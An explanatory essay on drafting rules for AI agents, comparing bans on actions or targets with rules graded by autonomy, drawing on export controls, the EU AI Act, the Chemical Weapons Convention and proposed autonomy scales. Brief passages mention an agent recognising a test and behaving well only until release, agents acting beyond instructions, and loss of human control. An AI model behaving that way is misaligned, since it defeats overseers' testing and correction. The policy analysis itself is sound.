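# Restricting AI by Type of Action or by Degree of Autonomy

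## Two ways to restrict an AI system, and how export control lists work

A statute, treaty or commercial contract can restrict an AI system based on what it does or how much it does on its own. The choice matters most for AI agents, which are programs built around an AI model that take actions with software tools instead of only producing text. An agent can search the web, run code or change the settings of other machines, with a person watching each step or with nobody watching.

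Suppose a maintenance firm uses an AI agent to repair faults on its customers' computer networks. One rule could forbid the agent to touch any system that controls a water or power supply. Another could forbid it to change anything on any network until a person has approved the change. The first rule would still let the agent delete an accountant's backups without anyone's approval. If an engineer approved, the agent could shut down a pump at a waterworks under the second.

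The target ban is an action-type rule, which applies because of what a system does or what it acts on. The approval rule is the simplest case of an autonomy-graded rule, which gets stricter or looser depending on how far a system acts without human involvement. A fuller version would have several levels. It might require only record-keeping for an agent that asks before every change, and outside audits for one that works unattended overnight. Either kind of rule needs a trigger, the fact that brings it into force. The target ban's trigger is the identity of the targeted machine, and the approval rule's is the absence of a person's consent. Much of the difficulty in drafting is finding a trigger that someone can verify afterwards.

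### Autonomy, agency and capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency, which writers on AI often treat as the same thing, and distinguishes both from capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. For the purposes of a rule, agency is the range of actions open to the agent, which its tools and permissions largely determine. Capability is how well the agent performs tasks, regardless of its permissions or level of supervision.

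Autonomy, agency and capability can each change while the other two stay the same. If the maintenance firm switches off the setting that makes its agent wait for approval, autonomy rises, though the model and tools are the same. If the firm keeps the approval step but gives the agent a password to the billing system, agency rises. If it switches to a better model but keeps the same passwords and approval step, only capability changes, and the agent now finds faults that the old model missed. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has very little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it works through large volumes of sums in the background without supervision.

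They also take one model, one set of tools and one request, and describe how the agent would behave at successive levels of autonomy, from a user who directs all the work to a user who only observes. These untested sketches make it plausible that autonomy is a design choice, but don't show whether a developer can hold an agent to the chosen level once customers start adjusting it.

Two details of the definition matter to anyone borrowing it for a legal text. First, the "user" may be another AI agent, so an agent that checks every step with a second agent could count as having low autonomy even with no human involved. A rule meant to secure human involvement therefore has to include the word "human". Second, the properties can be separated in design but are not independent in practice. Feng and colleagues accept that an agent's capabilities may influence its autonomy. For example, a firm is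 more likely to stop checking an agent that is rarely wrong.

### What a good rule has to do

This section compares the two kinds of rule using three tests. The first is verifiability, which is whether someone other than the regulated party can establish that it complied. A rule passes if two competent inspectors with realistic access would reach the same answer without taking the operator's word for it. To check the target ban, they would need a record of the machines the agent reached and an agreed view of which machines count as part of a water or power supply. To check the approval rule, they would need evidence that a person approved each change, and a logged click may be poor evidence that anyone read what they were approving.

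Resistance to evasion means that a party cannot easily follow a rule's wording while still doing what the rule was meant to stop. No rule prevents this completely, so the test is whether evading the rule would sacrifice about as much money or usefulness as obeying it. The target ban would fail if the firm could have its agent write a script for the waterworks and an employee run it without reading it. The approval rule would fail if one employee could satisfy it by approving nine hundred changes an hour.

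Durability is how long a rule continues to cover what it was meant to cover, and exempt what it was meant to exempt, as capabilities change. A rule is durable enough if it doesn't need revision more often than the people in charge of it can revise it. Durability therefore depends partly on institutions. Two companies can amend a contract in a week, but several dozen governments may need years to change a shared list, so the same wording could be durable enough for the contract but not nearly durable enough for the list.

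### From an international regime to a licence

Export controls have a long record of facing all three tests. A control list is a government's or regime's list of goods, software and technology whose export needs a licence. Many listed items are "dual-use", meaning civilian products that also have military uses.

An entry usually begins in one of four multilateral regimes, which are informal groups of states that agree on common lists. SIPRI, a Stockholm arms research institute, dates the Nuclear Suppliers Group to 1975, the Australia Group (on chemical and biological weapons) to 1985, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to 1987 and the Wassenaar Arrangement to 1996. The MTCR covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Wassenaar covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and it is the closest of the four to AI because its dual-use list has categories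 for electronics, computers and information security. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, an experts group works on the lists, and a plenary of all 42 participating states makes every decision by consensus and in confidence. The plenary normally meets once a year, in December. Because decisions require consensus, one state can block an entry, and SIPRI reports that Russia has blocked several.

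Governments then copy the agreed entry into their own law, because the regimes' lists are not legally binding. SIPRI notes that states keep some flexibility in how they apply them. In the European Union, the European Commission does this by amending an annex to the EU's dual-use regulation. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists six such amendments between September 2021 and December 2025. The Commission announced the next one on 14 September 2026. It brought in decisions that three of the regimes had taken in 2025, and added some advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The text of this routine update appeared in the Official Journal on 19 November, more than ten months after the end of 2025, according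 to AEB's *Check your material master*, a notice for exporters.

The exporter then has to work out whether the item is on the list. In the United States, this is the Commerce Control List, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. Each entry has a five-character code. In 2A226, for instance, the 2 stands for materials processing and the A for equipment and components, according to an introductory BIS guide. Under BIS regulations, the entry covers valves with all three of these characteristics: a nominal size of 5 mm or more, a bellows seal, and a body wholly made of or lined with aluminium, aluminium alloy, nickel or an alloy with more than 60% nickel. Such measurable properties, with their limits, are called control parameters. A 4 mm valve with the same seal and metal falls outside the entry.

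The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Classify your item* lists three options for exporters: ask the manufacturer for the code, request an official ruling, or classify the item themselves. Under the last option, the restricted party is often the first to decide whether the restriction applies. This does limited harm with valves, since anyone with a gauge and a materials test can check the answer later.

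The last step is licensing. Whether an exporter needs a licence for a listed item also depends on the destination, the end use and the end user, so a listing is not a ban. An official then weighs the particular transaction. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that BIS issues the licences and that the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications. A department that receives a referral has 30 days to make a recommendation, and disagreements go to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a higher one, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of American technology exporters by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

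The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* counts about 30,500 applications processed in calendar year 2025 and describes the work as expeditious. But a letter to the bureau that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released gives an average of 62 days per application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and criticizes indefinite waits for routine applications. Human officials can approve only so many requests in a given time, and a rule that required a person's consent for an AI agent's every action would require approvals at a far higher rate.

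EU governments refuse few dual-use exports. They authorised €77.6 billion of them in 2024 and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The refusals were over security risks in the end use, which the control parameters do not measure. The technical limits determine which exports governments review, and governments then decide each case by judging its purpose. The MTCR comes closer to a prohibition for its most sensitive items. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that the regime's 35 partner countries apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of drones able to carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and that the guidelines rule out exports of factories for making them.

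### Controls that do not rest on a number

Some entries use the phrase "specially designed" to control items according to the purpose or features they were designed for. The American definition has two stages, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) calls "catch" and "release". The first covers a broad range of items, and the second excludes some of them, including ordinary screws and parts already used in uncontrolled products. A garage-door opener sends a signal that could in principle set off an explosive charge, but the Bureau does not treat it as specially designed for detonation, because its range is short and its encoding too simple. This approach covers items that no single numerical threshold would identify, but it leads to a good deal of argument about wording.

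End-use controls, also known as catch-alls, extend to items that are on no list. In Luxembourg and Hungary, for example, an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted dual-use item if it has grounds to suspect that the buyer may intend a weapons-related use named in the EU regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The requirement depends on the buyer's purpose and on what the exporter knew or suspected about it.

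In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that specified exports or activities now need a licence. BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) warns that ignoring such a letter carries the same penalties as breaching any other licence requirement. The letters can be issued quickly. BIS sent them to chip companies in 2022 before issuing a general rule that October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer in that article objected that the items in such letters appear on no public list and that the treatment is unequal, since a competitor that has not received a letter does not have the same duty.

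### How far the comparison carries

The history of export control lists is good evidence of how people respond to written criteria for when a rule applies. Exporters have had decades to read entries narrowly, build products that fall just under a limit, and wait for slow committees, and drafters of AI rules should expect the same from developers. The history is weaker evidence of whether an inspector could determine what an AI system did on a given day.

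One reason is that lists govern transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a transfer as a shipment, transmission or release of an item, and each of those is an event with a date and at least two parties. A rule for the maintenance firm's agent governs conduct, which may involve thousands of small actions a day inside one company. Export controls sometimes also cover use after the transfer. The Congressional Research Service notes that an MTCR government that permits the export of a large drone must take responsibility for steps to keep it to its stated use. Some American drone sales also come with monitoring afterwards. But these measures are additions to a system in which the main check takes place when the item leaves.

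Physical items on export control lists also keep the properties they are classified by. A valve that measures 5 mm at the factory will measure 5 mm at the border, and somebody would have to redesign it to bring it under the limit. An administrator can remove an AI agent's approval step in seconds and restore it before an inspection. Agency is nearly as easy to change, since a new password or tool is enough to increase it. Export control lists do cover software, but a classification made at the time of export is a poor guide to how the buyer will configure the program next month. In this respect, the analogy probably makes both kinds of AI rule look more workable than they are, especially rules based on autonomy, because autonomy is so often a setting.

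Export control lists also test both approaches only indirectly, because most entries set technical limits rather than restricting a type of action or a degree of autonomy. Experience with control parameters bears mainly on autonomy-graded rules, since a level of autonomy is also a threshold on a scale and gives developers the same incentive to stay just below it. End-use controls are most similar to action-type rules, since both depend on what somebody does with a thing. The term "specially designed" is relevant to both approaches, because Feng and colleagues define autonomy by what a system was designed to do.

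A few definitions come closer to describing autonomy but don't quite do so. The American regulations define an unmanned aerial vehicle as an aircraft that can take off and keep up controlled flight and navigation "without any human presence on board". A drone under a remote pilot's constant control meets this definition as fully as one that flies itself. "Total control of flight", a term used in the navigation and avionics entries, comes closer. It means automated control of an aircraft's path to meet mission objectives, with responses to hazards and other aircraft in real time. But this term still describes what the equipment can do, so the equipment meets the definition even if the crew leaves the automation switched off.

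## Writing a ban on effects or targets

Anyone drafting an action-type rule for AI has to decide whether to restrict what a system can do or what somebody does with it. They also have to decide which effect or target to name, whose intention matters, and which exceptions to allow.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the best example of these decisions in a law already in force. The original text, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, took effect on 2 February 2025 and banned eight practices, including harmful manipulation, scraping facial images to build recognition databases, inferring employees' emotions, and live biometric identification by police.

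### Naming the effect and choosing when the ban applies

The maintenance firm's rule names a target by forbidding its agent to touch any system that controls a water or power supply. If the rule instead named an effect, such as interrupting a supply, the agent could adjust a pump as long as the water kept flowing. But it would break the rule by resetting an office router that the waterworks happened to depend on. A ban on a target is easier to check because a list of machines settles most cases, whereas an effect may appear days later and have several causes.

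The drafter then decides when someone breaks the rule. If the rule protects a waterworks' pumps, a ban on results applies once a pump stops. A ban on attempts also covers an agent that tries a password on the pump's controller and fails. A ban based on purpose applies when somebody supplies or sets up an agent to attack pumps, and a ban on capability applies if the model could attack one given access. A ban that applies earlier can prevent more harm, but it also forbids more harmless activity. A model that can repair an accounting firm's network can probably damage a waterworks too, so a capability ban could stop the firm from using an agent built on that model.

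The choice also determines how authorities enforce the rule. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a ban on a capability implies testing before release, while a ban on a use implies policing people's conduct. A ban on an outcome depends on incident reports and liability after the fact.

Article 5 applies at several of these points. Seven of the eight original prohibitions cover marketing a system or putting it into service as well as using it, so a supplier can be in breach before any customer uses the system. The ban on manipulation covers systems designed to distort people's behaviour and systems that merely have that effect. It requires only that significant harm be reasonably likely, so an authority can act before anyone is harmed. The authority must still show that the techniques were subliminal,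 or purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

### Emotion recognition at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. It also prohibits marketing a system for that use or putting one into service "for this specific purpose". Medical and safety uses are exempt. The main guide to interpreting the clause is the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the guidelines break the clause into four conditions, and a system that does not meet all four falls outside the ban.

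The words "for this specific purpose" protect a supplier who puts a product into service for something else, such as transcribing calls, even if the product could also infer emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that "infer" excludes software that only detects a frown or a raised voice, unless someone uses it to identify an emotion. "Emotions" excludes physical states, so an airline can monitor its pilots for fatigue. The Forum objects that physical states are hard to separate from emotions, because software can mistake expressions of pain or fatigue for emotions.

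The term that narrows the workplace ban most, "biometric data", does not appear in the clause. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) points out that under Article 3(39) of the Act, a system counts as emotion recognition only if it works from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The guidelines apply this limit to the workplace ban. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but software that infers emotions from written text is outside the ban. The employee may suffer the same consequences either way. An employer might try transcribing calls and analysing only the transcripts, and it is hard to predict how a court would treat that.

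The ban also depends on the setting. It covers recruitment but not customers, so software listening to a single call might be allowed to analyse the caller's voice but not the employee's. The exception for medical or safety reasons depends on intent, which will tempt employers to describe ordinary surveillance as accident prevention.

### Live biometric identification by police

Article 5(1)(h) deals with systems such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. Its qualifiers narrow the ban considerably, before any exceptions apply.

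| Words in the ban | What they leave outside it |
|---|---|
| "use" | Making and selling the system |
| "real-time" | Searching recorded footage later |
| "publicly accessible spaces" | Places closed to the public |
| "for the purposes of law enforcement" | Shops and other private users, whom data protection law still covers |
| "unless and in so far as such use is strictly necessary" | Searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; prevention of an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; locating suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

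Police who rely on an exception face further conditions. Their country must have passed a law allowing the exception, and they may only confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. They must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get authorisation for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if they are refused, they must stop and delete the results.

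This resembles export licensing more than an outright ban, which makes it easier to verify. Each lawful use leaves an application, a decision and a notice to two regulators. The paperwork does not reveal uses that police never declared, but an inspector can compare it with the cameras' records.

The exception also requires human involvement, since nobody may base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output. The drafters relied on a limit on autonomy to make the exception safer, even though the rule is about a type of action.

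### Whose intention matters

The supplier of an AI system and its user may have different intentions. Article 5 now addresses this explicitly for two practices, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added in July 2026. One is generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other is generating child sexual abuse material. Both also cover altering existing material. The original bill did not change Article 5, but several governments and political groups in the European Parliament pressed for the change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

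A supplier breaks the new rules if the system is intended to produce such material. It also breaks them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A user breaks them only by using the system for the purpose of making the material. According to the recitals, the ban does not cover accidental generation by users or prevent suppliers from developing the underlying technical capabilities.

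The foreseeability test stops a supplier from escaping the ban by disclaiming any bad purpose. It also lets a tester check before release whether the system can repeatedly be made to produce the forbidden material. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Because this standard changes with the technology, the rule is more durable, but compliance is somewhat harder to verify. Two competent inspectors could disagree about the same filter, and a filter that passes this year could fail next year.

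The exclusions are narrow and concrete. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoonish bodies or edits to existing material that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. The ban on abuse material allows authorised testing of whether a system complies.

Both prohibitions began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). That was 22 months after the original eight, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the 2025 guidelines do not cover the two new ones. A list of named effects omits whatever legislators did not anticipate or could not agree on. In this case, they noticed that the list did not cover widely used "nudification" apps and filled the gap fairly quickly by the standards of EU law.

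National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that none had announced any action under it by early 2026. The Forum also describes responsibility for enforcement as scattered. An Irish bill, for example, would divide the prohibitions among the central bank, the workplace relations body, the media regulator and the data protection authority. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. Until authorities decide some cases, the boundaries described above rest mostly on non-binding guidance.

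### "Intended purpose" and general-purpose agents

Basing a restriction on the supplier's intended purpose makes sense for a product with one use. It works badly for a general-purpose agent, because the same agent might reconcile accounts and screen job applicants, using tools and instructions the supplier never saw.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines this problem in the Act's "high-risk" category, which permits uses such as assessing students but attaches heavy duties to them. Classification depends partly on intended use, and agents are so adaptable that their use is hard to determine in advance. The paper found it unsettled whether a supplier could avoid the category merely by describing a different purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make that harder by counting a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its supplier consistently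 excluded high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the Act's existing categories cover agents in principle. An agent meets every element of the legal definition of an AI system, which expressly allows for "varying levels of autonomy". The duties that apply then depend on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. A recruitment agent that ranks CVs is high-risk regardless of its internal design. The Commission's guidelines support this reading for Article 5, since they apply the prohibitions to general-purpose systems and treat misuse as a form of use.

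Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether the Act covers agents from whether anyone can tell beforehand which duties a particular agent will attract. Nannini and colleagues make a good case that the Act covers agents, while Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duties can be predicted. Nannini and colleagues would have suppliers make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. That is realistic for an agent with a dozen fixed tools, but nobody can list in useful detail the possible actions of an agent that can browse the web and write its own code.

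Agents also create cases in which no person has the forbidden purpose. Suppose an employer asks an agent to find out why staff are leaving, and the agent, without being told to, runs recorded calls through an emotion classifier. The workplace ban arguably covers this, because the employer is using an AI system that infers emotions from voices. Under the narrower 2026 prohibitions, a user would not be in breach if an agent made a forbidden image without being asked. The supplier would be in breach only if the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards were inadequate.

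A drafter who wants to cover such cases should apply the ban to what the agent does under its operator's authority, and let intention affect the penalty. This is harsh on operators who could not have predicted the action, so a lower penalty for those who took proper precautions seems necessary. Without such a rule, the more an agent decides for itself, the more easily everyone involved can deny having had the prohibited purpose.

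### Red lines: banning uses or banning capabilities

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, seeks an international political agreement on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Schwab and colleagues report that its workshops converged on six areas:

- mass manipulation
- children's safety
- loss of control, meaning systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down
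- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons, for which bans on particular targets are one option

The campaign's proposals extend to uses but centre on capabilities, and would require independent testing before deployment.

Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Of these prohibitions, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. The count includes guidance and unpassed bills as well as statutes, but excludes military rules and the laws of the United States and China.

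Negotiators would find little existing wording to copy on the most serious risks. The study found one prohibition on help with weapons of mass destruction and none on offensive cyber capabilities. No prohibition defines the level of capability at which it takes effect. On loss of control, instruments in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI systems from autonomously hurting or deceiving humans. India's guidelines address the same danger with a rule based on degree of autonomy, calling for human approval of critical autonomous actions.

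Detection is another weakness. Schwab and colleagues found that 56% of the prohibitions didn't say who would notice a breach. The share was higher among absolute bans, at 27 of 39. They argue that this is because most absolute bans belong to criminal law or codes of ethics, where a breach comes to light only if somebody complains, the police discover it or an organisation fears for its reputation. Conditional bans usually belong to administrative systems that already have supervisors, as in the EU's rules on police cameras.

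Regulators can enforce a ban on a capability by testing for it before anyone is harmed, but they can enforce a ban on a use only after misconduct occurs. However, many dangerous capabilities are also useful. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. The EU's 2026 wording is a compromise that leaves the capability legal but forbids supplying it without adequate safeguards when the harmful result is foreseeable and reproducible. This is probably the better approach for most of the six areas, though it offers little protection where a single failure of the safeguards would be catastrophic.

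### How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles new substances

A similar problem arises under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, because many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses. The convention combines a general ban based on purpose with lists of named chemicals for inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, unless its owner intends it for a purpose the treaty permits, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Chlorine is therefore legal for purifying water but is a chemical weapon when put in a bomb. The types and quantities of chemicals must also be consistent with the permitted purpose. This gives inspectors evidence beyond the owner's word, since a hospital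 has no plausible medical use for a tonne of nerve agent.

The lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must routinely declare and which facilities the treaty's inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 carries the tightest limits. A chemical's absence from the schedules does not make it legal as a weapon.

The general ban covers new substances that are not yet on the lists. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type developed by Soviet scientists, against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal. The ban already covered the attack, but the routine declarations and inspections for scheduled chemicals did not apply to the agent because it was on no schedule. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change ever made to the lists. The additions took effect in June 2020,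 27 months after the attack.

Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the inspections, found a nerve agent similar in structure to the newly listed ones but not on the list. As before, the general ban applied immediately, without an update to the list.

An AI rule can combine a broad ban with a separate list in the same way. The maintenance firm's contract could forbid its agent to disrupt any water or power supply, and separately list the controllers whose access logs an auditor will check each month. The contract should state that the agent is not permitted to touch a controller just because it is unlisted. The comparison is limited, because a laboratory can identify a nerve agent from a sample, but no equivalent test reveals everything an AI model can do. The condition on types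 and quantities still applies well to AI. For example, an inspector can establish that a bookkeeping agent's password for a pump controller does not fit the agent's stated purpose, without proving what anyone intended.

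## Writing a rule graded by autonomy

Under a ban on effects or targets, the operator decides how closely to watch an agent. A rule graded by autonomy regulates that decision, so its drafter needs a scale of autonomy. Researchers have proposed several scales, which measure different things.

### What a drafter can grade

Suppose the maintenance firm's agent diagnoses faults alone but asks an engineer before changing anything. A drafter could grade the agent's autonomy by the engineer's role, the number of steps the agent takes before anybody checks, or the range of faults it can handle without help. The choice affects whether this agent counts as closely supervised.

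*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares several of the scales, including a four-level one from the OECD. A system at the OECD's first level only makes recommendations, one at the second acts if a person approves, one at the third acts unless a person stops it, and one at the fourth acts with no human involvement. The maintenance agent is at the second level, which the OECD calls "low-action autonomy". On the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, the engineer is an "approver", which puts the same agent at the fourth level. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring the risk of AI agents, reserves the lowest of its five levels for agents that need approval for every action. A clause that forbids agents "above level 3" is therefore meaningless unless it names the scale, and it would be safer to write out what the person has to do.

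The drafter also has to decide what the person approves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) separates goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, the agent's freedom to choose the means. An engineer who types "fix the fault" has approved only the goal. If the rule simply requires "human approval", the firm could argue that this instruction is enough, so the rule should require approval of the plan or of each change.

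### Grading the user's role

Feng and colleagues illustrate every level with the same example, in which a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022. At each level, the agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and use a computer's ordinary menus and windows.

| Level and user's role | How the agent handles the request | What the user can do |
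|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers code completions while the user plans and runs the research | Control the whole workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then reads reports while the user analyses the data | Take over any of the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and carries out the research, asking which topics to explore and whether its references are reliable | Comment, pause the work and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
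| 4. Approver | Chooses its own sources and data, and contacts the user only for login details or to confirm the report's format | Approve or reject, and decide beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | Does everything from the first search to the final report, working around obstacles | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

Some of these boundaries would be hard to apply in court. A level 3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent proposes a format and asks for a yes or no. Real agents will do both on the same day. Other boundaries depend on whether a control exists, such as a way for the user to take over or a step at which the agent must wait. Inspectors are more likely to agree about those, so they are better suited to a legal text.

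Another gap at Level 4 is that the agent must seek approval for consequential actions but may not reliably recognise them. Feng and colleagues list this as an open question. A drafter can close much of the gap by listing the actions that need approval, though the autonomy-graded rule then contains a small action-type rule.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the scale to sort the agents that companies build for themselves, with stricter controls at higher levels. This suggests that practitioners find the levels understandable, but it is not evidence that the levels predict harm.

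### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose putting their levels into practice with autonomy certificates, digital documents that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. A third party would issue each certificate, and they suggest government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as the evaluation group METR, or private companies.

The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent will behave at the claimed level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the issuer would grant the certificate. Otherwise, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case. The developer would store the certificate with the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents could read it. Inspecting the agent's code only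 partly solves the separate problem of how to measure its level of autonomy.

Each certificate would cover one operating environment and one technical specification, which includes the model, prompts and tools. A change to either could invalidate the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent may need approval. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may give it new tasks to divide with the user. The developer would then repeat the procedure, with a quicker review for minor updates.

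An administrator could still switch off an approval step on a certified agent, but the agent would then be operating above its certified level, and the operator would have no excuse. However, requiring renewal after "any change to the specification" is too broad a legal test. It would apply whenever a customer reworded a prompt, and a supplier that replaces its model every month would have to renew each time.

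A drafter should instead list the changes that void a certificate. These could reasonably include a new model, a new environment, a tool that can change or delete something in another system, and any change to when the agent must wait for a person. Prompt edits are still hard to classify, because the instruction to wait may be in the prompt. If separate software enforces the wait, customers can edit their prompts without putting the certificate in doubt.

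### Counting steps without a check

A drafter can count actions instead of judging anyone's role. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row before a human intervenes. The limit is meant to address existential risks, meaning human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe.

Osogami is responding to rules based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Osogami accepts that training compute predicts the risks of ordinary language models fairly well. But an agent can gain much of its reasoning ability from calculation it does while working. A limit on that calculation would also be hard to apply, because agents can store results for later,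 work in parallel or keep learning as they go.

Osogami argues that developers choose which actions an agent can take, so they can leave out obviously dangerous ones such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action is harmless under normal conditions, and a short combination is not much riskier. But nobody can be sure the risk stays low when the agent combines thousands or millions of actions, optimised towards a goal. Whether an action is dangerous also depends on the state of the world, which no regulator can fully observe, while the agent's actions are much easier to record.

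The limit then rises one action at a time. Osogami calls a sequence "acceptable" if its existential risk is low, and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. If there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T−1 consecutive actions are strongly acceptable, the regulator treats sequences of T actions as acceptable and allows them.

Suppose agents have a long, clean record of making up to nine changes without a check. The regulator may now allow ten, but it can't allow eleven until a record of ten-change sequences makes them strongly acceptable, rather than only acceptable. Each increase needs new evidence, unlike in mathematical induction, where one proof covers every later step. Osogami intends the resulting delay.

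The step from T−1 to T has several weaknesses. One is that experience can only sample the possible sequences, since an agent with 20 possible actions has 400 sequences of two actions but about 10 trillion of ten. Another is that the last action may be the one that matters. Five key presses will never open a lock with a six-digit code, however often someone tries, but six may. Osogami also warns that an agent might recognise a test and behave well until its release, which would make a clean record less reassuring.

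Osogami compares the step to allowing a model trained with 10^25 operations because models trained with 10^24 have proved safe. Researchers have measured how language models' performance changes with training compute, but the proposal includes no similar measurements for sequence length. Osogami concedes that length is not a direct proxy for risk and argues only that longer sequences make more dangerous outcomes possible.

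Under the proposal, a developer would describe the permitted actions, state the limit and how it counts actions towards it, and submit evidence that sequences shorter than the limit are safe. The developer could count only actions with outside effects, such as commands to other software or contact with people, and leave out internal reasoning. When several agents work together, the regulator would limit the size of their combined "action graph", a map of how their actions connect. Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

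### Are single actions harmless?

Much of this assumes that each action is safe by itself, which is often false for agents already in use. A single command from the maintenance firm's agent could delete an accountant's only backups. An agent with access to a bank account for buying things could also drain the account, as *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out, and one transfer might be enough to do it.

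Osogami would answer that the developer should have excluded such actions, and that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended to check. This keeps the argument consistent but rules out many useful agents. The count of steps would also mean very little for an agent that can run its own code, since running a script would count as one step even if the script made a thousand changes.

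The condition about normal circumstances also matters a lot. Restarting a pump is routine unless somebody is repairing it, and the proposal is designed not to rely on knowledge of such circumstances.

The list of excluded actions, which is an action-type rule, therefore provides most of the protection against sudden harm. Once the list is in place, a limit on steps adds protection against harmful combinations of actions. The limit would best suit an agent with a few fixed tools, since it would be fairly clear from the log whether the agent had stopped in time.

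### Grading the range of tasks, or assigning liability

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts a scale for self-driving cars to AI agents. An A.0 system can act only as dictated by its principal, the person or system it acts for. An A.1 system automates one task, and an A.2 system automates several while the principal stays ready to take control. An A.3 system handles most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions. An A.4 system handles all tasks alone in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system performs every task without oversight.

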